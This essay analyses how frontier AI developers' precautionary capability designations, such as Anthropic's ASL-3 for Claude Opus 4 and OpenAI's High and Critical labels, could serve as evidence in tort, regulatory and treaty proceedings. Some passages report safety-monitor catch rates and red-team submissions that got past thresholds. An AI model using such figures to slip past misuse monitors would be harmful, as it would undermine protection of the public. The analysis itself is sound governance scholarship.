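# AI developers' own capability designations as legal evidence: admissions, standards of care and the effect on candour

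## What does a developer declare when it designates a model high-risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, for instance by coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. Some have also published frontier safety frameworks, which set in advance how much ability calls for extra protection and what that protection will be. A company makes a capability designation when it announces that a model has reached a threshold in its framework, or that it is treating the model as though it had.

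The practice is young. The earliest frameworks appeared in September 2023, and by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) twelve companies had published one by December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

Designations are public and dated, and the people who write them know the model better than any outsider. A lawyer for an injured person would want to use one as evidence, either against the company that wrote it or against a rival that published none. A regulator might too, as might a state in a treaty dispute with the company's government. No court appears to have ruled on a capability designation as of December 2026. How existing rules apply to them is therefore still mostly a matter of prediction, and much will depend on exactly what the company said.

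### How a framework works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first designation in May 2025 under version 2 of its framework. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its March 2025 text, sets out the whole procedure. An amendment that May changed only which kinds of thieves the company's security had to stop.

The procedure starts from a threshold. The relevant one, CBRN-3, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree.

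When a new model is notably more capable than the last one Anthropic fully examined, staff next run a comprehensive assessment. They test versions without safety training, because refusals to answer dangerous questions can mask a model's knowledge. They also assume that attackers may get around the safeguards or steal the model.

Staff then write up the results, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide. Anthropic has to make the case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it undertakes to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even without proof that the model is dangerous. It warned in a footnote that this could go on for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

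Acting as though the model has passed means applying a fixed package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One half of the package makes the model hard to misuse, and the other protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. If Anthropic could not apply the package, it would have to use equally strong interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or even delete the weights. Anthropic also promised to publish the key evaluation and deployment materials with sensitive details removed.

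OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar but uses different names. It has had two levels, High and Critical, since April 2025, when the company dropped "low" and "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends how to classify a model and judges whether its safeguards are enough.

### The two determinations of 2025

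Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 as what it called a "precautionary measure". In the accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that "we have not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". Opus 4 had done so much better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the stronger standard.

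Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying safety document, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It added that it did not have "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" create severe biological harm, its threshold for High capability.

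Anthropic's and OpenAI's designations are both precautionary. Each developer could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold, but did not find that it had. Their statements differ in ways a lawyer would notice. Anthropic said that it had not finished deciding, while OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence, which is compatible with having considerable evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

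Anthropic's account is also unclear about whether its policy required the safeguards. Under the policy, a company that cannot show a model to be safely below the threshold must upgrade, so the safeguards look compulsory. Yet in the launch announcement Anthropic said that it had "proactively decided" on them, and that the policy let it use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. It may matter a great deal later whether a firm's own rules required a precaution or the firm chose it. The definition is also inconsistent, because the policy refers to helping people make or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while a footnote in the Anthropic report paraphrases this as "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying", which is easier to satisfy.

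The evidence behind the two decisions was mixed. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested", and the model did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. OpenAI published more detail:

- On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but stayed below the median expert, who scored 42%.
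- On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors, though all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, were above the average human score of 40%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
- Seven invited experts thought it could help trained researchers a lot. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

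OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that small gains could together take a model over the threshold. This reason for caution does not depend on any single score.

A day after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported without this caution that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". It had taken OpenAI's definition of the level and stated it as a fact about the model. A juror who hears "classified as High" could easily do the same.

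### Four claims in one announcement

A high-risk designation combines four kinds of statement: a test result, a judgement of risk, a choice of safeguards and a promise.

| | Claude Opus 4, Anthropic, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related proxy tasks | Ahead of earlier models on some biology tests, level with them on others |
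| Judgement of risk | Need for ASL-3 not ruled out, evaluation still going on | No definitive evidence of High capability, but a crossing is plausible |
| Choice of safeguards | Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, tighter security for weights | Refusal training, monitors on all of the agent's traffic, account bans |
| Promise | To keep improving the protections, with an option to remove them if the model proves to be below the threshold | That the safeguards prevent severe harm by the routes OpenAI considered |

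One of these can hold without the others. A test score can be accurate even if the judgement drawn from it is wrong, and a company can add safeguards without believing that the model needs them. The promise concerns the future, so the company can break it even if everything else in the announcement was true when it was published.

The two companies' promises also differ in strength. Anthropic conceded that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards on, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Results in the same OpenAI document cast some doubt on that claim. On deliberately hard examples, the monitor for biology conversations caught about 84% of the dangerous ones. Of 179 submissions from expert testers, 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either fixed those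 16 before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed. The whole system may miss fewer dangerous conversations than the monitor alone, since an attacker also has to get past the model's own refusals and the account checks. Still, "cannot" is a strong word, and a claimant's lawyer would probably focus on that sentence first.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally because developers face a collective action problem. Its goals for future safety work, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", go into a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". The numbered safety levels remain only as names for existing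 protections. For help with known types of chemical and biological weapon, the company plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, so what it adopted as a precaution in May 2025 is now a standing plan.

The main public document is now the Risk Report, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly deployed models and some that the company uses only internally. The current version, 3.4 of July 2026, also published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires each report to give:

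- the evidence about what the models can do and the safeguards in place;
- the risk that remains after the safeguards;
- whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the thresholds;
- whether, and why, the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Designations remain, but they are now part of a longer argument that includes the company's own weighing of danger against benefit, which the 2025 announcements mostly lacked. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when it views a model as posing significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models make that model's own contribution to the risk small.

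Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, and they changed the meaning of two thresholds. In February, a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could give significant help towards catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Since May, it has had to be able to stand in for the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit, and the benchmark for harm is COVID-19 itself. The threshold for automated AI research was at first the ability to compress two years of past progress into one. It now has two alternative tests. One concerns replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, and the other a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone who quotes a designation therefore has to check which version was in force when it was made.

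OpenAI has kept its capability levels, and its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify as a category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, but the new document uses slightly different categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

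The precautionary wording became routine. OpenAI repeated the ChatGPT agent version almost unchanged for GPT-5, its next major model. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said of a coming model called Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Less than four weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". A model can meet that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help.

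This second statement is a finding. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. That build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and the model needed 12 more hours to defeat the official release. However, Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. Notebookcheck reported that Astra remains at High in biology.

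Judging by the Astra sequence, OpenAI seems to use different wording when it cannot exclude a High capability and when it has found one. That makes it harder to argue that "treat as High" in its 2025 statements was a polite way of saying "is High". But the precaution came only a few weeks before the finding, and a claimant could argue that a company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability has been warned about it.

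### The legal vocabulary

Tort is the body of law under which a person who suffers harm can claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused it. The most common tort is negligence, and a claimant has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant, or people like the claimant, an obligation to take care.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of caution that a reasonable person or firm would have used.
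- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered an actual injury or loss.

A designation is most clearly useful for proving breach, because it is some evidence of what the firm knew and when. It is much less useful for proving causation, because whether a particular attacker got decisive help from the model or could have managed with textbooks depends on evidence about the attack.

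Lawyers also separate admissibility from weight. Admissibility is the judge's decision whether the court may consider the evidence. Weight is how far the evidence convinces whoever decides the facts, usually a jury in an American damages trial and almost always a judge in an English one. In US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, though a judge may still exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A precautionary designation might therefore be admitted but fail to persuade the judge or jury.

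The civil standard of proof generally requires a claimant to show only that a fact is more likely than not. "No definitive evidence" is compatible with a probability well above or well below one half, so a court cannot tell from the phrase alone whether that standard is met.

A developer's designation could be used as evidence in three kinds of proceeding. In a civil suit, one private party seeks compensation from another. In a regulatory case, a public authority enforces a statute or rule. The authority can often compel a company to hand over documents, and in many cases it need not show that anyone was hurt. A treaty dispute is between states, so the developer is not a party, and the tribunal decides whether the developer's government met its obligations to the other state. International tribunals exclude little evidence, and the parties argue mostly about how much weight it deserves.

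### Firm A and Firm B

An invented case can test the rules. In May, Firm A announces that it cannot rule out that its new model gives novices serious help with biological weapons. It designates the model high-risk in biology as a precaution and adds filters that block dangerous answers. Firm B releases a model with similar test scores, makes no designation and adds no filters. In September, someone uses one of the two models to cause harm.

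Neither firm has found that its model crossed the threshold. If the model was Firm A's, the victims will quote the designation as evidence that the firm saw the danger, and Firm A will point to the filters. If it was Firm B's, the victims have no statement from the defendant to quote. They have only its test scores and what Firm A said and did about similar scores.

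## Is a designation an admission, and what can it prove?

In a suit against Firm A over the September attack, the victims would want the jury to read the firm's May announcement. Firm A would probably object that the announcement is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the speaker was not under oath, the jury could not watch them speak, and the other side could not cross-examine them. A system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model, has all three defects.

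The victims' lawyers might reply that the announcement is an "admission against interest", but that phrase mixes up two rules of evidence. A precautionary designation easily meets the rule on opposing-party statements but would probably fail the rule on statements against interest.

### Two rules behind one phrase

In US federal courts, a statement is not hearsay under Rule 801(d)(2) if a party offers it against the opponent who made it. The committee that drafted the rule explained, in notes printed with it in the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), that these statements are admissible because of the adversary system, and that nobody has to show that they are trustworthy. A company has little basis to object that it could not cross-examine itself. The speaker does not need first-hand knowledge either, and the usual limits on opinion evidence do not apply. Both exemptions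 matter for a designation, because it is a judgement by senior staff who may not have run any of the tests.

Rule 804(b)(3), on statements against interest, is much narrower. It applies only when the speaker is unavailable as a witness, for example because of death, serious illness or a valid claim of privilege. The statement must also have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The US Supreme Court explained in *Williamson v. United States* that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. The Court also read the rule as covering only the incriminating remarks themselves, not the harmless parts of a confession.

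A designation would be hard to admit under this second test. A developer might publish one to help its reputation, since doing so advertises its caution to customers and regulators. Its staff can also usually testify, so it is hard to call the company unavailable.

None of this matters when the author is the defendant. The drafters wrote that when an opponent offers a party's own words, "there is no occasion to inquire whether it is against interest". In 2011 they took the word "admissions" out of the heading of Rule 801(d)(2) because it confused people. A statement can fall within the rule even if it "admitted" nothing and did not harm the speaker when made. Firm A's announcement is therefore an opposing-party statement, and Firm A cannot keep it out by showing that the announcement was favourable to the firm.

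California's rules also matter because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there. A California state court applies the state's evidence code, while a federal court applies the federal rules of evidence even when state tort law governs the claim. Section 1220 of the California Evidence Code (2024) has much the same effect as the federal rule for a party's own statement. The California Court of Appeal noted in *People v. Ruiz* (2016) that section 1220 covers all of a party's statements, whether or not they would be called admissions.

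### Who speaks for the company?

A company speaks through people, so courts must decide whose statements count as its own. The system card is an easy case because the company issues it under its own name. California judges usually reach the same result under section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code, which covers statements by someone the party authorised to speak on the subject.

An employee's private message is harder to treat as the company's admission. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(D), a federal court will admit it against the employer if it concerned a matter within the employee's job and the employee wrote it while still employed, even without permission to speak for the company. The drafters adopted this rule because the older test, which asked whether the employer had authorised the statement, kept out too much useful evidence. Employers rarely authorise statements that damage them.

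California has no equivalent provision. The California Law Revision Commission, which advises the legislature, proposed one in the 1960s but dropped it after a State Bar committee objected that employees' unauthorised remarks can rest on faulty knowledge. When the commission's staff reconsidered the idea in 2003, they had a newer concern that people write careless and indiscreet things in work email, but they also saw that excluding such messages might make corporate wrongdoing harder to uncover.

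California courts have since narrowed the gap. In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022), a couple who had bought a truck with a troublesome diesel engine offered internal Ford documents as evidence. The California Court of Appeal held that most of them counted as Ford's own statements, because the evidence showed what their authors' jobs involved. These authors included the director of the diesel programme and an engineer who looked for patterns in dealers' calls for help. A purchasing manager's email, which described the engine's launch as "not going well", did not count because the couple had proved his job title but not his duties. The court also held that an email signature could not prove its author's job title.

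*Bowser* suggests that a job title is enough by itself to show authority to make admissions for a company only when its holder is near the top. The court cited an earlier California case about a drug manufacturer, in which the title "Director of Regulatory Affairs" did not show that its holder could admit that nobody had determined the product to be safe. An AI developer's safety staff might make a similar statement.

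Whether an executive speaks for the company also depends on the subject of the statement. In the California Court of Appeal's *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc.* (1997), a vice-president had told his managers about a plan to replace managers over 40, which he had just heard at a meeting with the company's president. The trial judge excluded this as hearsay. The appeal court reversed, because passing company policy down to subordinates is part of a vice-president's job. It added that he could not have spoken for the company about why one particular manager had lost his job, since he had no part in that decision. By the same reasoning, a safety executive who tells staff that "we are treating this model as High" probably speaks for the developer about the designation, but probably not about whether the model helped a particular attacker.

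Applied to an AI developer, these rules would probably work out as follows when a claimant wants to prove that a statement is true:

| Statement | Federal court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Admissible as the company's own | Admissible as authorised |
| Biosecurity tester's message about test results | Admissible if testing was part of the job | Admissible with proof of the tester's duties |
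| Salesperson's message about the same results | Probably inadmissible | Probably inadmissible |
| Former tester's blog post, written after leaving | Inadmissible as an employee's statement | Probably inadmissible |
| Outside evaluator's report | Admissible if the developer adopted it | Admissible if the developer knew its contents and adopted it |

A company adopts someone else's statement when it shows, by words or conduct, that it accepts the statement as true. Section 1221 of the California Evidence Code (2025) requires knowledge of the statement's contents, and the drafters of the federal rule thought this would ordinarily be essential too. A developer comes close to adopting an evaluator's finding when it quotes the finding as a reason for its designation, but not when it prints the finding and explains why it disagrees. The developer's position is less clear when the evaluator publishes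 a critical report alone. Silence can count as adoption where a person would have been expected to protest if the statement were untrue, but a company may ignore a report for many reasons.

An employee may not need to do much to adopt someone else's statement. In *Bowser*, one of the Ford engineers had passed on a technician's view of what was causing repeated engine trouble. The couple had no evidence of the technician's authority, but the court held that the engineer had adopted the technician's statement. A safety manager at an AI developer might do the same by forwarding an evaluator's draft report with the comment "this matches what we saw".

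A message that fails all of these tests may still reach the jury for another purpose, because the hearsay rule bars only statements that a party offers for their truth. In *Bowser*, the purchasing manager's email and two documents with no known author were admissible to show that the Ford employees who received them knew about the problems.

### Evidence that the company can contradict

A designation admitted as an opposing-party statement is an evidentiary admission, which does not bind the judge or jury, according to a St. John's University legal memorandum. The developer can still call the scientists who ran the tests, explain its choice of words and argue that the designation was a mistake.

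A judicial admission, by contrast, is a formal concession in the lawsuit itself, usually in a party's written pleadings. It takes the fact out of dispute, so the other side doesn't have to prove it, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Evidentiary admissions and judicial admissions* (2019) explains. In a 1997 appeal reported by FindLaw, the court held the Soo Line railway to a statement in its own complaint that it had provided services to another railway.

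Courts want such concessions to be clear. The D.C. Circuit (2011) rejected a taxpayer's argument that the government had admitted he did not commit fraud in certain years by giving up all its tax and penalty claims for those years. The court held that the government had not deliberately, expressly and unequivocally admitted this. A developer that applies its High safeguards while saying that it lacks definitive evidence similarly accepts the consequences of a finding without making the finding. The comparison is only suggestive, because the decision was unpublished and concerned formal concessions.

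A developer can still turn its designation into a binding admission through careless litigation. Suppose the victims allege in their complaint that "the model met the High threshold" and Firm A admits it in its answer. Firm A could not contest the point at trial unless the judge let it amend its answer. In federal court, failing to deny the allegation would generally have the same effect.

### What the judge may keep from the jury

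Federal Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The rule therefore favours admission, and harm to a party's case is not enough to exclude evidence. In *O'Mary*, the trial judge had excluded the vice-president's statement as "very, very prejudicial" under section 352, California's counterpart to Rule 403. The appeal court called this reasoning a "classic error", because the most informative evidence is often the most damaging.

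Firm A's better argument is that jurors would misunderstand the announcement, as Fortune did with OpenAI's. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases involving industry standards and internal policies. The disputes routinely depended on whether the evidence would help or mislead the jury, though they describe their pool of cases as relatively small.

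Instead of excluding a designation, a judge can tell jurors to consider it only as evidence of what Firm A knew, or forbid the victims' lawyers to call it a finding. Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can also have any other part introduced that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. If the victims quote "high-risk in biology", Firm A can have the jury hear "we cannot rule out" straight away. Given these safeguards, most judges would probably let a designation in.

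English courts would hardly need this debate, because the Civil Evidence Act 1995 ended the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases. Judges instead decide how much weight a statement deserves, considering factors such as whether its maker had a motive to misrepresent and whether the document was edited or written collaboratively for a particular purpose. System cards meet both descriptions, so an English judge might discount their reassuring passages. English civil cases also rarely have a jury that the statement could mislead. A formal admission made in an English lawsuit does bind the party, unless the court allows the party to withdraw it.

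### What a designation can prove

The strongest use of a designation is to prove **notice**. The victims need to show that Firm A had been told of the danger or knew of it before the attack, and the announcement shows this even if the underlying judgement was wrong. It also gives a date by which the firm had notice. But it proves notice only of the danger it describes, so a designation in biology does not show that the firm knew its model could break into a bank.

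The law can also treat a company as knowing what it should have found out, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability has described a gap in its knowledge, and the victims can argue that a reasonable firm would have closed it. If Firm A ran no further tests between May and September, a court might treat it as knowing what those tests would have shown. How long a firm can reasonably leave the question open is unclear. OpenAI reached its finding about Astra within weeks, but Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for a much longer wait.

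**Foreseeability.** A developer will argue that it should not have to answer for the choices of a third party who criminally misuses its model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says the modern trend is to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and argues that this is harder to claim when companies have acknowledged the risk themselves. A designation is an especially clear acknowledgement because it identifies both the kind of attacker and the kind of harm.

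A designation is less useful for proving foreseeability than it seems. Van der Merwe and his co-authors call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", which judges sometimes use to reject claims they consider unfair. Some courts have also protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse. And a designation about helping novices is weak evidence that a developer foresaw harm a model causes on its own initiative. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a system's autonomy makes it harder to show what its developer foresaw. A misuse designation would not solve that problem, though one about autonomous behaviour might.

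**Feasibility of safeguards.** A claimant often has to answer the objection that nobody could have done better. A developer that says in its system card that it screens every conversation for dangerous biology has shown that such screening is possible, at least on that product and at that date. This evidence is most useful when the developer left the same filter off another product or switched it on late. It does little against Firm A, which had its filters running from the start, because the victims would have to argue for better filters, and an announcement about the existing ones does not show that better ones were available. Whether a company's own safeguards also define what reasonable care requires is a separate question.

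**State of mind for punitive damages.** American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, under tests that vary by state. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, fraud or oppression, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent generally has to be involved. A designation could help prove that involvement, since at Anthropic, for example, the chief executive took part in designation decisions.

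However, knowing about a risk does not by itself prove that a firm disregarded it. The jury in *Bowser* awarded about $254,000 in punitive damages, six times the $42,310 it gave under the state's warranty law, and the appeal court upheld the award. The punitive damages rested on fraud. Ford's staff knew that parts were failing at excessive rates, and some of their emails said that this should be kept secret. Publishing a designation and adding filters looks like the opposite of that behaviour. The firm would look much worse if it later removed the filters without saying so, or if internal messages showed that staff had already found the capability when the firm announced that it could not rule it out. English courts award comparable damages only in a few narrow situations.

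### What it leaves to be proved

A precautionary designation is weak evidence that the model has the capability. To prove that it does, the victims would need the test results and an expert witness to explain them. The rules do not stop a jury from inferring the capability from the designation alone, but a verdict based only on that inference would be easy to overturn.

Even a firm finding would not show that the model caused a particular harm. In cases about toxic chemicals, American courts ask whether a substance can cause a disease and, separately, whether it caused this patient's disease. That distinction seems apt here. OpenAI's finding about Astra is good evidence of what the model can do, but it does not show that any particular intruder used Astra or needed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose password was stolen may never learn that AI was involved. In a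 case about a biological attack, the important evidence would probably be the attacker's conversation logs and expert evidence on what the attacker could have managed without the model.

A designation also does not prove that the developer was careless. A driver who notices ice on the road knows about a danger, but whether she is careless depends on what she does next. Firm A can argue that it recognised the danger and responded with filters. Because it announced the designation and the filters together, the jury would hear about both.

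### How much does "we cannot rule out" weaken the evidence?

The victims' best argument is that tort law has never required certainty. A factory owner who cannot rule out that a boiler will explode has been warned, and the possible harm here is far worse than a boiler explosion. The victims would add that Firm A's conduct was more revealing than its words, because it spent money on filters and put up with complaints from legitimate biologists, which firms do not do over risks they think are imaginary. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(a) gives this point some support. It treats conduct as a statement only if the person intended it to assert something, so a precaution that was not meant to communicate anything is not hearsay. The drafters thought such conduct was less likely than words to be insincere, although its weight depends on the motive behind it.

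Firm A's best argument is that its announcement, even if completely true, does not assert the capability. The victims want to prove that the model could seriously help a novice, but Firm A said only that it did not know whether it could. A framework like Anthropic's 2025 policy puts the burden of proof on the company, while in court the burden is on the victims. Treating "not shown to be safe" as "shown to be dangerous" would let the victims rely on a burden of proof that Firm A had imposed on itself as a precaution.

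A designation is weaker evidence of a capability when the developer designates more cautiously. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 models come close to the threshold and 20 of them have the capability. A very cautious developer designates 19 of those 20, and also 40 of the 80 that lack it. Of its 59 designated models, about 32% have the capability. The designation is relevant because it raises the probability from 20% to 32%, but that is still well short of "more likely than not". A more selective developer might designate the same 19 and only 8 of the others, in which case its designation would raise the probability to about 70%.

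The more readily a developer designates its models, the less each designation proves about what they can do. This is a good argument for a cautious firm, but to use it, Firm A would have to show how it makes these decisions and how often its precautions turn out to be unnecessary. That would mean putting its testing records before the court, and the victims' lawyers would probably then seek the messages its staff wrote about those records.

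The hedge "we cannot rule out" helps Firm A much less on notice and foreseeability, because both concern what the firm knew about a risk, and the phrase describes that knowledge. I expect a court to treat the wording as a strong response to the claim that the model was dangerous, but as weak support for any argument that the firm was unaware of the risk.

### The May announcement in court

The jury would probably hear Firm A's announcement, including the hedge. If the attacker was a novice working on a biological weapon, the announcement would be strong evidence of notice and foreseeability. If the attacker was a trained virologist, Firm A could argue that it had warned about a different danger, and the victims would answer that the general kind of harm was the same. The announcement would be weak evidence of whether the model could really help or did help in September.

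One internal message could change this. Suppose that in June a biosecurity tester at Firm A wrote to a colleague that the model had talked her through a step that used to require an expert, and that the filters had missed it. A federal court would admit the message as evidence that what she wrote was true, because testing was her job and she still worked there when she wrote it. In California the victims would first have to prove what her duties were. Either way, "we cannot rule out" would no longer accurately describe what the firm knew, and the victims could then argue for punitive damages.

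Firm B cannot avoid all of this by staying silent. The drafters of the federal rules noted that a party's books and records can be used against it even if it never meant to show them to outsiders, and Firm B's test scores are such records. If the scores resembled Firm A's, the victims could argue that Firm B knew of the danger or should have known, and Firm B would have no filters to cite in its defence. Firm A has filters, so its dispute with the victims would mostly be about whether they were good enough.

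## Can a firm's own safeguards set the standard of care it is judged by?

Firm A switched its filters on in May, four months before the attack. If it had waited until October, the jury might never have heard about them. A safety step that a party takes after an injury, and that would have made the injury less likely, is called a subsequent remedial measure. Federal Rule 407 bars the other side from using evidence of such a measure to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, a product defect, or the need for a warning.

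The committee that drafted Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is a poor admission of fault, because people also make repairs after pure accidents. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which the committee found more impressive, was that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. Courts had already applied this principle to repairs, new safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees.

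### Before or after the injury

In 1997 the committee made clear that Rule 407 covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm, and not earlier ones, even those made after the product left the factory. Most precautionary designations come before any harm, since the developer adds the safeguards at launch. The rule therefore does not exclude evidence of Firm A's filters.

That will usually help Firm A, but an early safeguard can also count against the firm that adopted it. Suppose Firm A had put the filters on its chatbot in May but waited until October to add them to the service that other companies use to build on its model. If the attacker used the unfiltered service in September, the victims could show the jury the May filters and ask why the firm had not applied them everywhere. Rule 407 would exclude only the October change, which came after the attack.

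The same safeguard can also be a subsequent measure for some victims and an earlier one for others. If a firm adds new filters in July, between attacks in June and September, the filters are a subsequent measure only for the June victims.

Evidence of a later measure can still be admitted for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. The committee's example was a 1961 appeal in which the court let the jury hear that Boeing had redesigned an aircraft part after a crash, because the redesign showed that a safer design was possible. A defendant can avoid this by conceding feasibility. If Firm B adds filters in October, it can concede that filters were feasible all along and argue only that a reasonable firm did not need them. If it tells the jury that no workable filter existed, the court will probably admit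 evidence of the October filters.

### Safeguards on the next model

When a model causes harm, its developer will often add safeguards to the next one. Rule 407 covers this kind of change, because a manufacturer usually improves its later products and cannot improve the unit that caused the injury. Federal courts disagree about whether the change must be a response to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan 2022) contrasts two medical device cases.

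In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), a patient wore a cooling device continuously after foot surgery and lost most of a toe. The maker later changed its label to warn against such long use. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of the new label from evidence. It held that the label could be excluded whatever the maker's motive, as long as the change made the injury less likely.

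The second, *In re Davol* (2021), concerned a surgical mesh for hernias. A federal trial judge in Ohio refused to exclude evidence of what the makers had done after the patient's operation, because he read the rule against such evidence as requiring a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. Otherwise, he reasoned, the rule would cover a measure taken ten years later.

AI developers release new models every few months and add safeguards to them for many reasons. If Firm B filters its next model because of the September attack, both approaches exclude evidence of the filter. If it adds the filter because the model reaches a threshold in its framework, *Chlopek* would still exclude the evidence and *Davol* probably would not. The *Davol* approach creates an odd incentive, because it gives more protection to a firm that reacts to a disaster than to one that improves its safeguards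 on a schedule.

McQuillan nevertheless prefers it. She argues that judges can still exclude unrelated changes as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial. Firm B would have a good argument for exclusion, because a filter added because a new model is more capable is weak evidence that the old model needed one. Neither decision binds the federal courts in California, where a suit against Anthropic or OpenAI would be likely.

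### Analyses after an incident

Rule 407 protects repairs made after an accident, but generally not the investigation that led to them. In *Rigsbee v. City & County of Honolulu* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied this distinction in a case about a firefighter who died after suffering head and neck injuries while training on a rescue watercraft. The fire department had written a report with a timeline, findings, contributing factors and recommendations, and the city asked the court to exclude it. The judge admitted everything except the recommendations, reasoning that a first step towards finding out whether a remedy is needed is not itself a remedy.

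The firefighter's estate had agreed to leave out most of the report's recommendations, but it wanted to include a passage from the recommendations section that listed activities the department had identified as hazardous. The judge excluded the passage because of where it appeared in the report, though she let the estate question witnesses about the same subject. The layout of an incident report can therefore affect what a jury reads.

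Her order relied on decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings also bind federal trial courts in California. But the distinction is not entirely clear even in the Ninth Circuit, which treated disciplinary proceedings against a police officer as a remedial measure in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986).

An AI developer that publishes an account of how an attacker got past its filters should expect a jury to read the findings, but a judge would probably exclude the list of planned fixes if the victims offered it to prove fault. A designation that follows the attack is harder to classify. If Firm A writes in October that it now believes the model meets the threshold, that statement would probably be admissible because it is a conclusion about the model, much like the fire department's findings. Evidence of the new filters that go with the designation probably would not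 be. If the firm announces both in one sentence, the judge would have to separate them.

### California's narrower rule

California's counterpart, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, excludes evidence of later precautions only when it is offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct. The exclusion therefore does not cover strict liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care.

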